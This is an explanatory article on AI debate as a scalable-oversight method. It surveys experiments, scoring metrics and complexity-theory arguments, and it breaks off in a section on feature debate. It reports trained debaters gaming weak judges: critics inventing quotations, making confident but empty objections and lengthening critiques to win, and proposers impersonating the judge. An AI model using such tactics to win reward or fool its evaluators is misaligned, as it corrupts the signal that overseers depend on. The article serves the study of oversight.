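# Does AI debate reward more substantive argument?

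## How AI debate works

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems in which two of them argue in front of a judge and the judge picks a winner. The judge may be a person or another AI model, and is usually less capable than the debaters. In the original proposal, the verdict also serves as the debaters' training reward, so they learn to produce whatever wins. Proponents hope that true, well-supported claims will win.

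AI debate addresses the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to supervise a system that is better at a task than its supervisor. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate the easiest tasks, such as labelling an image, and a model can learn them by imitation. Harder tasks are ones a person cannot perform but can recognise when they are done well, such as a robot doing a backflip. On the hardest tasks a person can do neither, because the behaviour is too complicated to follow or the answer has a flaw too subtle to notice. OpenAI's plain-language account of the paper, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives the example of an AI system that coordinates a large set of industrial robots. If people who cannot see the flaws rate such a system's work, they will sometimes reward flawed work, and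 training will reproduce it.

One remedy is to have a second AI system point out the flaws. But a claimed flaw may itself be false, so the first system needs a chance to answer, and then the second needs a chance to answer that. Irving and colleagues turned this regress into a game with five steps:

1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
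3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and each side tries to maximise its chance of winning.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters arguing over the best place for a holiday. The first says Alaska. The second says Bali because it is warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which the judge had not considered, so the judge would now choose Alaska. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither side thinks another statement would change the judge's mind.

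### One debate, turn by turn

Several recent experiments use an asymmetric version of debate, in which a proposer offers an answer and a critic attacks it. Some papers call them Alice and Bob. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google language model this way on competition-style maths problems. Their paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, includes several of the resulting debates in full.

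In one of the problems, $y = \frac{3}{4}x$, $x^y = y^x$, and $x + y$ is a fraction $r/s$ in lowest terms. The task is to find $r + s$. The proposer takes logarithms of the second equation, substitutes the first, and gets $x = 256/81$ and $y = 64/27$. These add up to $448/81$, so the proposer correctly answers 529. The proposer also studies the function $\ln t / t$ to show that two different numbers can satisfy $x^y = y^x$.

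The critic speaks next, asking the judge to check the analysis of that function carefully, especially its derivative, and calling the passage crucial. It identifies no error, and there is none. The answer does not depend on the passage, since the substitution fixes $x$ without it. Kenton and colleagues wrote two prompts for the critic, and one describes roughly this behaviour: a critic that finds no mistake should not concede, but should direct the judge to the part of the solution that most needs checking.

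In its rebuttal, the proposer explains the passage's purpose and says the derivative is standard and correct. The judge is a smaller model, which the researchers weakened further by turning off its private reasoning. It rules for the proposer in a few sentences, saying the critic raised no valid challenge.

Another of the printed debates goes the other way. Its problem comes down to three positive numbers whose product is 1. Their sum is $E$, the sum of their reciprocals is $8 - E$, and the task is to find the smallest possible value of $E(8 - E)$. The proposer argues that $E$ can be as small as about 3.62 and computes its answer from there. The critic, working under a limit of 100 words, objects that no three such numbers exist at that value: they would have to be the roots of a certain cubic equation, and at $E \approx 3.62$ that equation has only one real root. The judge works through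 the algebra, finds the objection sound and rules for the critic. (The true minimum is about 15.97; the proposer had 15.86.)

Both critiques are short and confident, and both point the judge to a specific place in the solution, but only the second contains something that could settle the matter.

Kenton and colleagues score a debate by running the judge on it eight times and averaging the votes. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, the proposer's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. They instruct the judge to decide only whether the proposer's final answer is correct. Flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer, so a judge that accepts that a step has failed may still have to solve the problem alone.

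Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts, then uses these numbers to update the model. The training procedure picks one turn of the debate and has the model write several alternative speeches in response to the same earlier exchange. The debate then continues from each alternative to a separate verdict. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the better-scoring speeches become more likely. Suppose two critiques of one solution leave the proposer with six votes and two votes respectively. They earn the critic 0.25 and 0.75, and the update pushes the model towards whatever set the second critique apart, which may be a real error it found or a firmer tone. Apart from penalties for bad formatting and for exceeding the word limit, the update depends only on the judge's votes, so the truth of a critique counts only as far as the judge can detect it. The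 judge does not learn during training.

In these experiments, a single model plays both roles under different prompts, and the results of both roles update the same parameters. This is called self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself or a copy of itself. Irving and colleagues borrowed the idea from programs that learned Go and chess this way, and expected each side's progress to force the other to improve.

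### What experimenters compare debate with

Experimenters test what an opponent contributes by comparing debate with setups that have none. In the single-player baseline, the proposer still trains on the judge's verdict, but there is no critic. In consultancy, one AI system argues unopposed for an answer before the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses consultancy to imitate ordinary training on human feedback, where a rater hears only from the system under evaluation.

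Studies set up consultancy differently, which affects how good debate looks by comparison. Carro and colleagues assign the consultant the true statement in one run and the false one in another, and let the judge ask it questions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that forcing a consultant to defend answers it would not endorse can make the baseline artificially weak. In their "open consultancy", the model argues for the answer it produced itself, so a gain over this version is better evidence that the critic helped.

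Training on verified answers uses no judge. The proposer earns 1 if its final answer matches an answer key and 0 otherwise. Kenton and colleagues treat this as a rough ceiling on what any judge-based training could achieve. People want debate for tasks that have no answer key, but researchers test it on problems that do have one, because they can hide the key from training and use it afterwards to measure whether the answers improved.

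That measurement matters because of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. The usual sign is that reward rises while accuracy on the hidden answer key falls. When a debate judge does the scoring, this is called judge hacking. A proposer can persuade the judge to accept a wrong answer, or a critic can persuade it to reject a right one.

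This kind of training takes a lot of compute, so some studies approximate it with best-of-N sampling. The experimenter draws N responses from an unchanged model, scores them all and keeps the highest scorer. A larger N selects more strongly for winning. But best-of-N can only select responses the model already gives occasionally, whereas training can gradually lead it to speeches it would almost never have produced at the start.

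### Kinds of debate

Debate can be a way to train a model or a way to help a judge with a particular question, and what an experiment can show depends on which it studies. Irving and colleagues meant it as training. They wrote that once the debaters are trained, a user can stop after step 2 and take the answer without a debate. Carro and colleagues instead gave judges debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and recorded what each judge believed before and after reading, without training the debaters. Such a study measures judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the correct answer. It can show how a debate affects its audience, but not how debaters would argue after thousands of rounds of reward for winning. A training study can show that, and its first measure is usually proposal accuracy, the share of the proposer's answers that are correct by an independent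 check. The study by Elasky and colleagues falls between the two. It trains no models, but it measures how accurately the judge labels the proposer's answers, because a later training run would use those labels as its reward.

Debaters may choose what they defend, or the experimenter may choose for them. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose freely in the finished method so that nobody would have to lie. For experiments, they recommended naming one honest debater and one liar in advance, reasoning that if the honest debater beats any liar, a system trained to play well would end up honest. Assigned sides have been common since. In one debate that Carro and colleagues generated, the question is what United States policy on supersonic aircraft did in the 1970s. One debater must argue that it constrained an existing market, which is true, and the other must argue that it concentrated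 on exploratory research. The researchers required each debater to keep to a consistent position because models trained to be truthful might otherwise end up saying the same thing in different words.

An assigned liar has no true case to make, so part of what it says will be misleading however well the protocol works. Training cannot improve its answers either, because it does not choose them. Proposer-critic debate avoids both problems for the proposer, which can give the best answer it finds. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic may agree with the proposer, and both can win. But under the reward that Kenton and colleagues use, the critic gains only when the proposer loses votes, so a critic facing a correct solution is in much the same position as an assigned liar.

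The last difference is the debaters' advantage over the judge. In 2018 no AI system could out-argue a person in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues gave the debaters more information than the judge instead of better reasoning. Both debaters could see a handwritten digit that the judge, a small image classifier, could not. Each named a digit, then they took turns revealing single pixels. They could choose which pixels to show but not alter them. The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, while an honest player debating a liar won on 88.9% of the digits when six pixels were revealed.

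Later studies replaced the image with a reading passage that only the debaters could see. A debater can then add something substantial just by quoting a line the judge has never seen. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that some of the earlier gain came from fetching evidence rather than from better checking of arguments. In their own experiments, and in those of Kenton and colleagues, the judge sees the whole problem and the whole answer, and the debaters' only advantage is greater capability. In one pairing, the debater, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, solves 62.5% of a set of abstract grid puzzles unaided, while the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solves 12.5%. A critic must therefore explain something the judge could already see, in a way the judge can follow. This is closer to the situation for which Irving and colleagues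 designed debate, and a harder test of whether arguments are substantive.

Substance here means the part of an argument that can be checked and that bears on whether the disputed claim is true, such as the objection about the cubic equation above. The question of whether debate rewards substance has three parts. The first is whether, within a single debate, the rebuttal and later replies add anything that helps decide the dispute beyond what the answer and first critique contained. The second is whether a critic rewarded for winning over many rounds of training finds more real errors or only gets better at sounding as if it has. The third is whether, when the debaters grow stronger and the judge does not, their arguments become more informative to the judge or just harder for it to resist.

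## What counts as substance in an argument, and how it can be measured

An argument can win a debate, be sincere and easy to follow, and even lead the judge to the right verdict, without containing anything sound that bears on the dispute. Testing whether debate rewards substance therefore means looking at something other than who won. A critique has substance to the extent that:

1. it names a specific error, such as a step in a proof or an input on which a program fails;
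2. the error exists;
3. the error matters to the conclusion in dispute;
4. the judge is able to check it;
5. it answers what the other side last said, if the other side has already spoken to the point.

The objection that no three numbers could add up to the proposer's claimed sum meets all of these criteria. The critic who told the judge to look hard at a derivative gave a location but didn't name an error. A rebuttal has substance when it addresses the error the critic named and shows, in a way the judge can check, that the error is absent or harmless.

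A critique can have some of these marks without the others. Kenton and colleagues found that trained critics questioned whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. Such an ambiguity may well exist, but it seldom changes the answer. Critics facing a weakened judge invented quotations from the proposer's solution, which are specific but refer to text that doesn't exist. Skipped steps are harder to classify. Critics pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped, but the final answer may still be right.

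If the judge must be able to check the error, what counts as substance depends partly on the judge. A correct objection that only an expert could follow may be useless to a weak judge, who can accept it only on trust.

Persuasiveness, honesty, clarity and length are easy to confuse with substance. Persuasiveness is an argument's effect on the judge, which is what the reward measures. Honesty concerns what the speaker believes, so an honest critic can still report a flaw that isn't there, and a bluffing critic can happen to name a real one. Clarity helps a judge check a claim, but a false claim can also be clear. Length is a poor guide to substance. In early runs without word limits, Kenton and colleagues saw critiques grow until the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer text. They then imposed limits, but warn that these can stop a critic from explaining a subtle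 error properly.

### The vocabulary of argument quality

Researchers who build software to grade essays and search for arguments have had to make similar distinctions. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed theories from Aristotle onwards and sorted them into three kinds of quality:

- **Logical quality**, or cogency. The premises are acceptable, they are relevant to the conclusion, and together they are sufficient to support it.
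- **Rhetorical quality**, or effectiveness. The argument persuades its audience. Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style and good arrangement all contribute.
- **Dialectical quality**, or reasonableness. The argument helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept, which includes rebutting the objections one could anticipate.

In these terms, a debate judge's vote measures effectiveness. Substance is mostly cogency, plus the dialectical duty to answer objections.

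Substance differs from cogency in that it depends on whether premises are true, not just acceptable. Wachsmuth and colleagues call a premise acceptable if it is rationally worthy of belief, a standard they use because truth is often unclear. Ivanova and Gubelmann (2025) argue that the field has gone too far in this direction, with dialectical considerations displacing the older logical ideas of validity and soundness. Maths problems and programs don't need this substitute for truth, since one can check whether a claimed error exists. Questions of policy or research strategy may require it, so substance is hardest to measure on the tasks for which people most want debate.

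Wachsmuth and colleagues also had three annotators score 304 short arguments from online debate sites on a scale of 1 to 3. Scores for cogency and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.41 for clarity and cogency. The higher figure may overstate how closely persuasiveness tracks soundness, because the same people scored both qualities. They rated a text as effective if they expected it to persuade, and an annotator impressed by the logic may have raised both scores. Rewarding persuasion may also be less safe than the correlation implies, because the writers had not been trained against a fixed judge. A correlation among ordinary arguments could disappear once a training process starts searching for arguments that have one quality without the other.

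Rebuttal was the rarest quality in the collection. By majority score, 231 of the 304 texts got the lowest mark for answering foreseeable objections, and one text got the highest. Debate should have an advantage here, since debaters don't have to anticipate objections.

### A right verdict for a wrong reason

In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment published two critiques that show how little a verdict can depend on the quality of the argument behind it. Both address the same wrong answer to a programming problem about a tree with $N$ arms, each $M$ vertices long, joined at a central vertex. A walker starts at the centre and moves to a random neighbour at every step. The program must compute the expected number of steps until the walker has visited every vertex. The only sample available for checking the program has $N=2$, $M=2$ and an answer of 20.

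The proposer's program returns

$$NM(NM+N-1).$$

This matches the sample. The comments in the code mention a derivation but show only the check against the sample.

In the losing critique, the critic tests the formula at $N=2$, $M=1$, where it gives 6. The critic also calculates the true value as 6 and decides the formula is "accidentally" right. After a few more tests, it asserts that the formula can't hold in general. The judge gives the proposer a 0.59 probability of being correct. In the winning critique, the critic tests the same case, calculates the true value as 4, and concludes that the formula is wrong. After this critique, the judge gives the proposer a probability of 0.

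Neither critic got the value right. By this reference's own calculation, it is 5. With two arms of length one, the first step always takes the walker to one of the two outer vertices. Let $T$ be the expected number of further steps to reach the other. The walker steps back to the centre and then out again, and half the time it returns to the vertex it has already visited and has to start over. So

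$$T = 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}T,$$

which gives $T=4$ and a total of $1+4=5$. The same method gives the sample answer. With $N=2$ and $M=2$ the tree is a line of five vertices, and the walker takes 4 steps on average to get from the middle to either end, then 16 to cross to the other end, making 20.

The losing critique looks better on a closer reading. Extending the calculation to any number of arms gives

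$$M^2\left(2N\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N\right)-1\right).$$

The losing critic had suggested that the true answer would involve this kind of sum, called a harmonic number. It had also said the formula was almost certainly wrong for $N=3$, $M=2$, where the formula gives 48 and the true value is 40. Both critiques contained a real counterexample. The losing one also gave some of the reason for it but no number to prove it, while the winning one gave a false number.

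The winning critique has some substance because it directs the judge to an input on which the program fails. A judge who redid the sum would find 5, reject the critic's 4, and still rule correctly against the program. But this judge had to reply with a single word and show no working, so there is no evidence that it redid the sum. A grader who looked only at whether the verdict was correct would give this critique full marks. Arcadia Alignment's caption for it reads "successfully computes a counterexample", but the critic's computation is wrong, even though the input is a counterexample.

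In another case from the same appendix, the critic correctly identifies a flaw in a program but fails to demonstrate it. The program must find the cheapest mix of two machine types that reaches a required capacity. It uses ternary search, which compares two points inside a range and discards the part beyond the worse one. This is safe only if the cost first falls and then rises across the range. The critic objects that rounding can break this pattern and offers two examples. The critic's own figures show that the program gets both right, and the critic ends by saying that a larger case could go wrong. Arcadia Alignment conclude that even their strongest critic couldn't find a working counterexample here.

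The critique came very close to a valid counterexample. In its first example, one machine type adds 2 units of capacity for a price of 3, the other adds 3 units for 4, and the required capacity is 6. The critic lists the costs of using zero, one or two of the larger machines as 9, 7 and 8. By this reference's own calculation, the middle figure should be 10, so the cost rises and then falls, as the critic had claimed was possible. If the required capacity is 9 instead, the program wrongly returns a cost of 13, when three of the larger machines would cost 12. A grader who marked this critique as empty because its examples failed would overlook a real flaw that the critic described correctly.

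Some of this untidiness arises because Arcadia Alignment turned off the critics' private reasoning to save money, so the critics' false starts appear in the text the judge reads. Arcadia Alignment notes that a critic may go through several supposed flaws before settling on a real one, and by then the judge has reason to distrust the critic.

### Scoring the answers and the verdicts

Checking critiques in this way takes time, and most studies rely on quantities they can compute from an answer key. Proposal accuracy is the simplest, and it matters most if people will eventually use the proposer's answers without a debate. But it covers only final answers, not the reasoning behind them, and it doesn't directly measure the critiques. Arcadia Alignment explain that proposal accuracy can rise without better critiques because the proposer can improve even if the judge doesn't become more accurate,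 as long as the judge's verdicts favour correct answers on average.

The other common measures treat the judge as a classifier that sorts proposals into correct and incorrect. There are four possible outcomes:

- $TP$ (true positives): correct proposals the judge accepts
- $FN$ (false negatives): correct proposals the judge rejects
- $FP$ (false positives): wrong proposals the judge accepts
- $TN$ (true negatives): wrong proposals the judge rejects

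Judge accuracy is then $(TP+TN)/(TP+TN+FP+FN)$. Suppose 70 of 100 proposals are correct. A fairly good judge accepts 60 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. A harsh judge accepts 10 correct ones and no wrong ones. A third judge accepts everything.

| Measure | Fairly good judge | Harsh judge | Judge who accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| False acceptance rate | 33% | 0% | 100% |
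| False rejection rate | 14% | 86% | 0% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Youden's J | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0 |
| MCC | 0.52 | 0.22 | undefined, usually set to 0 |

The judge who accepts everything scores well above the harsh judge on accuracy, but the harsh judge is a better source of reward. The harsh judge rewards only correct answers, though not many of them, while accepting everything gives a proposer no reason to be right.

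Splitting accuracy into two error rates removes this problem. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong proposals that the judge accepts, $FP/(FP+TN)$. The false rejection rate is the share of correct proposals that it rejects, $FN/(FN+TP)$. Elasky and colleagues regard false acceptance as the worse error in training, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas false rejection only withholds a reward from a good answer. That holds for the proposer, but if the critic gains whatever the proposer loses, a false rejection rewards the critic for attacking a correct solution. False rejections are therefore at least as important to track when measuring whether critiques stay substantive.

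Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, combines the two rates in one number:

$$J = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP} - 1.$$

J equals the acceptance rate for correct proposals minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection earns 0, J is how much more reward a proposer earns on average by being right than by being wrong. A judge whose verdicts don't depend on correctness scores 0, however often it accepts.

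The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{A\,R\,C\,W}}.$$

Here $A$ and $R$ are the numbers of proposals the judge accepts and rejects, and $C$ and $W$ are the numbers that are actually correct and wrong. MCC runs from −1, where every verdict is wrong, to 1, where every verdict is right. For the fairly good judge, MCC is $(60\times20-10\times10)/2100$, or 0.52. Kenton and colleagues chose MCC because it uses all four outcomes, depends less than accuracy on the mix of right and wrong proposals, and falls whether the judge becomes too lenient or too harsh. They define reward hacking as a fall in MCC during training.

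MCC still depends somewhat on the mix of correct and incorrect proposals. If the fairly good judge's two error rates stay the same but the proposer improves until 90 of the 100 proposals are correct, J stays at 0.52 while MCC drops to about 0.40. MCC can therefore fall because the proposals have improved, even if the judge has not got worse. If the proposer's accuracy rises only from about 65% to 75%, roughly the range in Kenton and colleagues' debate runs, the effect is about 0.02, which is too small to worry about. In a study where the proposer improved a great deal, the drop could be mistaken for judge hacking.

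### The dispute over macro-F1

Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1. An F1 score measures how well a judge identifies one class of proposals, penalising both the ones it misses and the ones it includes by mistake. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the scores for the correct and the incorrect class:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}+\frac{2TN}{2TN+FP+FN}\right).$$

The argument for macro-F1 is that a judge in consultancy tends to agree with whatever it hears, which gives it high accuracy when most proposals are correct. In a comment thread under a blog post on the experiments in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal give the example of a judge that always agrees with the consultant. If 60.8% of the answers are right, its accuracy is 60.8% but its macro-F1 is only 0.378. The arithmetic is correct, but they also say that one of their own judges, Claude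 Opus 4.5, behaved this way. That is doubtful, because their results table lists its macro-F1 in consultancy as about 0.62, which a judge that always agreed could not reach.

The thread began with a commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments and thought macro-F1 might favour debate unfairly. If two judges guess at random, and one accepts half the proposals while the other accepts 90%, macro-F1 gives the first a higher score. So if debate only makes judges accept fewer proposals, it will seem to make them more discerning. The commenter gave the two scores as 0.5 and 0.18. When half the proposals are correct, the second is actually about 0.40, so the distortion is real but smaller than the comment implied. In the table above, macro-F1 ranks the judge who accepts everything slightly above the harsh judge, even though only the harsh judge's decisions carry any information about which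 proposals are correct.

Earlier experiments could avoid the problem by assigning the true side half the time and reporting accuracy. Elasky and colleagues couldn't do this because their proposers choose their own answers, which are right 55% to 78% of the time in the stronger pairings.

They made two checks in reply. First, for one pairing on programming problems, they calculated what judges would score if they guessed at random but accepted proposals as often as the real judges did. The result was 0.498 at debate's acceptance rate and 0.487 at consultancy's. This difference is about one point, while the measured gap was 14, so a shift in how readily the judge accepts proposals explains very little of the gap. Second, they recalculated their results with Youden's J, which gives random guessing a score of zero. Debate's advantage remained statistically significant in all five settings where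 they had claimed one.

This establishes that an advantage exists, but its size depends heavily on the measure. With the same two models on maths problems, debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points of macro-F1, 6.3 points of balanced accuracy (the average of the judge's success rates on correct and on wrong proposals) and only 2.5 points of accuracy. Elasky and colleagues published the random-judge comparison only for the programming pairing, so the commenter's worry may be more serious in maths.

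### Measuring the arguments themselves

None of these scores would show that the winning critic in the tree problem got its sum wrong, because they only compare verdicts with answers.

Win rates between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved at different points in training, can help show whether debaters are improving. In self-play, a steady win rate may mean that neither side is learning or that both are improving at the same pace. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues had proposers debate critics saved slightly earlier or later in training. If later critics win more often against the same proposer, the critics have improved, but possibly at bluffing rather than at finding errors. For example, a critic could also win more often by learning to put its accusations in bold type.

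Someone has to read the debates to find out which. Kenton and colleagues did this with partly automated help, and their accounts of skipped steps, quibbles and invented quotations come from that reading. Elasky and colleagues instead applied a questionnaire to the judge's responses, asking whether the judge worked the problem through for itself and whether it cited what the debaters had said. For the programming tasks, they sampled about 20 transcripts for each of the four outcomes. They report rates of checking only for correct verdicts, and for one pairing the rate in debate was 98%. In the blog post, they report that the same judge's recall, the share of cases it should catch that it did catch, fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They suspect that the judge was largely rubber-stamping the critic. The 98% figure can't rule that out because it covers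 only correct verdicts.

Readers also disagree. When seven of Wachsmuth and colleagues scored a trial set of comments using simple guidelines, their agreement was at most 0.22 on any quality, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With better guidelines and three annotators, the two who agreed most reached 0.44 on cogency and 0.26 on emotional appeal. Readers should agree more on whether a program contains a named error, because that question is much narrower, provided they redo the critic's work instead of just following it.

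The most direct measure would be the share of critiques whose stated flaw is real, tracked by turn and by training step. For programs, much of this checking could be automated. When a critic names an input, a script can run both the proposed program and a trusted solution on it and compare the results. On the tree problem with $N=2$ and $M=1$, the proposed program would return 6 and the trusted solution 5, so the input is a true counterexample, but the critic's 4 is wrong. For maths, someone would have to recompute the disputed step.

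The share of critiques that name a real error depends on how many flaws there are to find. If a critic attacks every solution and finds the real error in half of the wrong ones, then 15% of its critiques name a real error when 30 of 100 solutions are wrong. If the proposer improves until only 10 are wrong, the share falls to 5%, though the critic is as good as before. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving critics from different stages of training the same set of solutions and reporting the share separately for right and wrong ones. Concessions would need a separate count, since a critic that concedes names no flaw. For rebuttals, the equivalent measure is the share that address the flaw the critic named and are correct about it.

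No study of debate appears to report this share, either by turn or by training step. Elasky and colleagues come nearest. They found that when their critics misjudged a proposal, it was usually by endorsing a wrong answer rather than objecting to a right one. But they didn't train those critics, and they scored whether the critic was right to object, a test that the critic who answered 4 would pass. Kenton and colleagues tracked the frequency of one behaviour through training as a percentage, which was proposers with no opponent writing remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. They describe the real and invented flaws that critics pointed out, but give no figures for them.

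## The argument that winning a debate requires substance

Since nobody has counted how many real flaws trained critics find, the hope that debate rewards substance still rests largely on an argument about incentives. Irving and colleagues made it in 2018, and it has four premises:

1. A lie is harder to sustain than to expose.
2. The debaters can narrow a large dispute to a single step that the judge is able to check.
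3. Because the game is zero-sum, each debater gains by exposing the other's errors.
4. In self-play, any improvement on one side makes the game harder for the other side, which then has to improve too.

If all four premises hold, a debater does best by making true claims that survive attack and by attacking only real errors. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters would settle into this behaviour at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. They treated the premise about lying as their central claim and said that only experiments could show whether it holds in a given setting.

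### Narrowing a dispute

The premise about narrowing has the best support, because in some cases it has been proved. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version, the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 64. The answer is 18, but the proposer claims 19. The judge can add and can test whether one number is prime, but won't test all 64.

The proposer must split any disputed range in half and state a count for each half. The two counts must add up to the count already claimed, so if that total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong. The critic picks that half, and the proposer has to split it again.

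| Range the critic disputes | Proposer's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 0 |
| 51 | 1 | 0 |

After six splits, the proposer has to claim that 51 is prime. The judge divides it by 3, gets 17 and rules for the critic. If the proposer had said 18 and counted correctly throughout, the critic would have lost whichever ranges it picked. Winning this game requires substance because the critic has to find a false claim that affects the total, and the judge can confirm that it is false.

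Doubling the range adds only one split. For all the numbers up to $2^{100}$, which is about $10^{30}$, the debaters need 100 splits and the judge still tests one number. The debate stays short because it follows a single path through the possible arguments. Irving has since described debate as a faster way to evaluate a large computation. The debaters choose which branch to examine instead of following every branch, which would take an exponential amount of computation.

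Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. They replace the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question $q$. The debaters have unlimited computing power. What the judge can decide then depends on who speaks to it:

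- With no help, the judge computes $H(q)$. It can solve the problems in the class P.
- If one system offers evidence $x$, the judge can solve problems of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, where some piece of evidence passes its check. These make up the class NP. To show that a large number isn't prime, for example, the system names a factor and the judge divides.
- If a critic may answer with $y$, the form becomes $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$. The proposer wins if it has an opening that survives every possible reply.
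- If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the pattern continues as $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \dots H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)$. This covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Training a single system on the judge's approval corresponds to NP, and debate corresponds to PSPACE. Complexity theorists generally believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go when the number of moves is limited. A novice can't tell whether an expert's opening move was good, but can watch two experts play on from it and count the score at the end.

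In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) extend this result by asking how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define debate query complexity as the minimum number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly, and use it to characterise the problems that debate can decide efficiently.

### What the theorem takes for granted

For any problem in PSPACE, there is *some* polynomial-time judge, chosen to suit that problem, for which optimal debate gives the right answer. That judge applies its checking procedure without mistakes, so the theorem doesn't show that debate works when the judge is a tired person or a small language model that reads a critique and forms an impression. Irving and colleagues infer that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can do, but whether people are above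 it is an open question.

The theorem also assumes optimal play, which is demanding even in the prime game. A critic may know that 19 is wrong without knowing which half contains the error. If it disputes the correct half, the proposer can defend that half honestly and win with a false total. An honest proposer can also lose if it knows that the total is 18 but has to guess one of the smaller counts. So the honest side must know the truth at every level of the dispute, and narrowing the dispute fails if neither debater can locate the flaw, as in an obfuscated argument.

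Random processes cause a different difficulty. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a long simulation in which each step involves some chance. A dishonest proposer can choose a convenient but plausible outcome at every step and reach a very improbable final result, and the critic can't point to any single bad step. Irving and colleagues left open how to design a natural protocol for such cases.

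They also conceded in their plain-language account that self-play is not guaranteed to reach optimal play or correct statements. A 2025 post, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, sets out a research agenda for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute. It lists what debate needs before it can reliably reward the right behaviour: guarantees that training explores enough strategies, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input.

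### The pixel experiment

Irving and colleagues tested the premise about lying in their experiment with handwritten digits, where an honest player and a liar took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They ran it with four pixels and with six, in two versions. In one, the liar had to name its false digit in advance. In the other, it could change its claimed digit during the game, and it won if the judge guessed any wrong digit.

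| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player's win rate, liar free to change story | Honest player's win rate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Irving and colleagues suggest the result occurs because an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie.

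The usually cited rise from 59.4% to 88.9% compares two different tasks. The judge had to choose among ten digits when it saw random pixels, but only between the two digits the players had named when the liar was committed. With an uncommitted liar, the judge still chooses among all ten, so the closer comparison is between 59.4% and 74.4%. That is still a sizeable gain, considering that a liar chose half the pixels. The committed version was also harder on the honest player in one respect, because an image counted as a win for the liar if any of the nine possible lies succeeded.

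The results support the premise that lies are hard to sustain, at least when the liar can't change its story. When the liar had to commit to one digit, its win rate fell by about 25 percentage points with four pixels and about 14 with six. But the rules of the game also affected which lies could succeed. The liar did especially well when it claimed that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that this happened because players could reveal only pixels with ink, so the honest player couldn't refute an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

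Both players were untrained and chose each move by running 10,000 search simulations with full access to the judge. The experiment therefore shows what near-optimal play looks like against one fixed judge, but not whether training would lead debaters to play that way.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything, but each could reveal one pixel, which was guaranteed to be accurate. If the honest player points to a cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass, but then has to explain why there is no green just above or below it. When Irving and colleagues played informally, the honest player tended to win. They usually had to limit how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because people struggle to make up detailed lies. An AI system that writes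 fluent text in seconds may have much less difficulty.

### Misleading with true statements

A debater can also mislead without lying. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) generalizes the pixel game into a model called feature debate. The world is a list of features, and the correct answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Each debater states an answer, then they take turns revealing $N$ features each, which they can't misreport. The judge knows how likely each possible world is at the start and updates correctly on each feature it sees, except that it ignores that the debaters choose what to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

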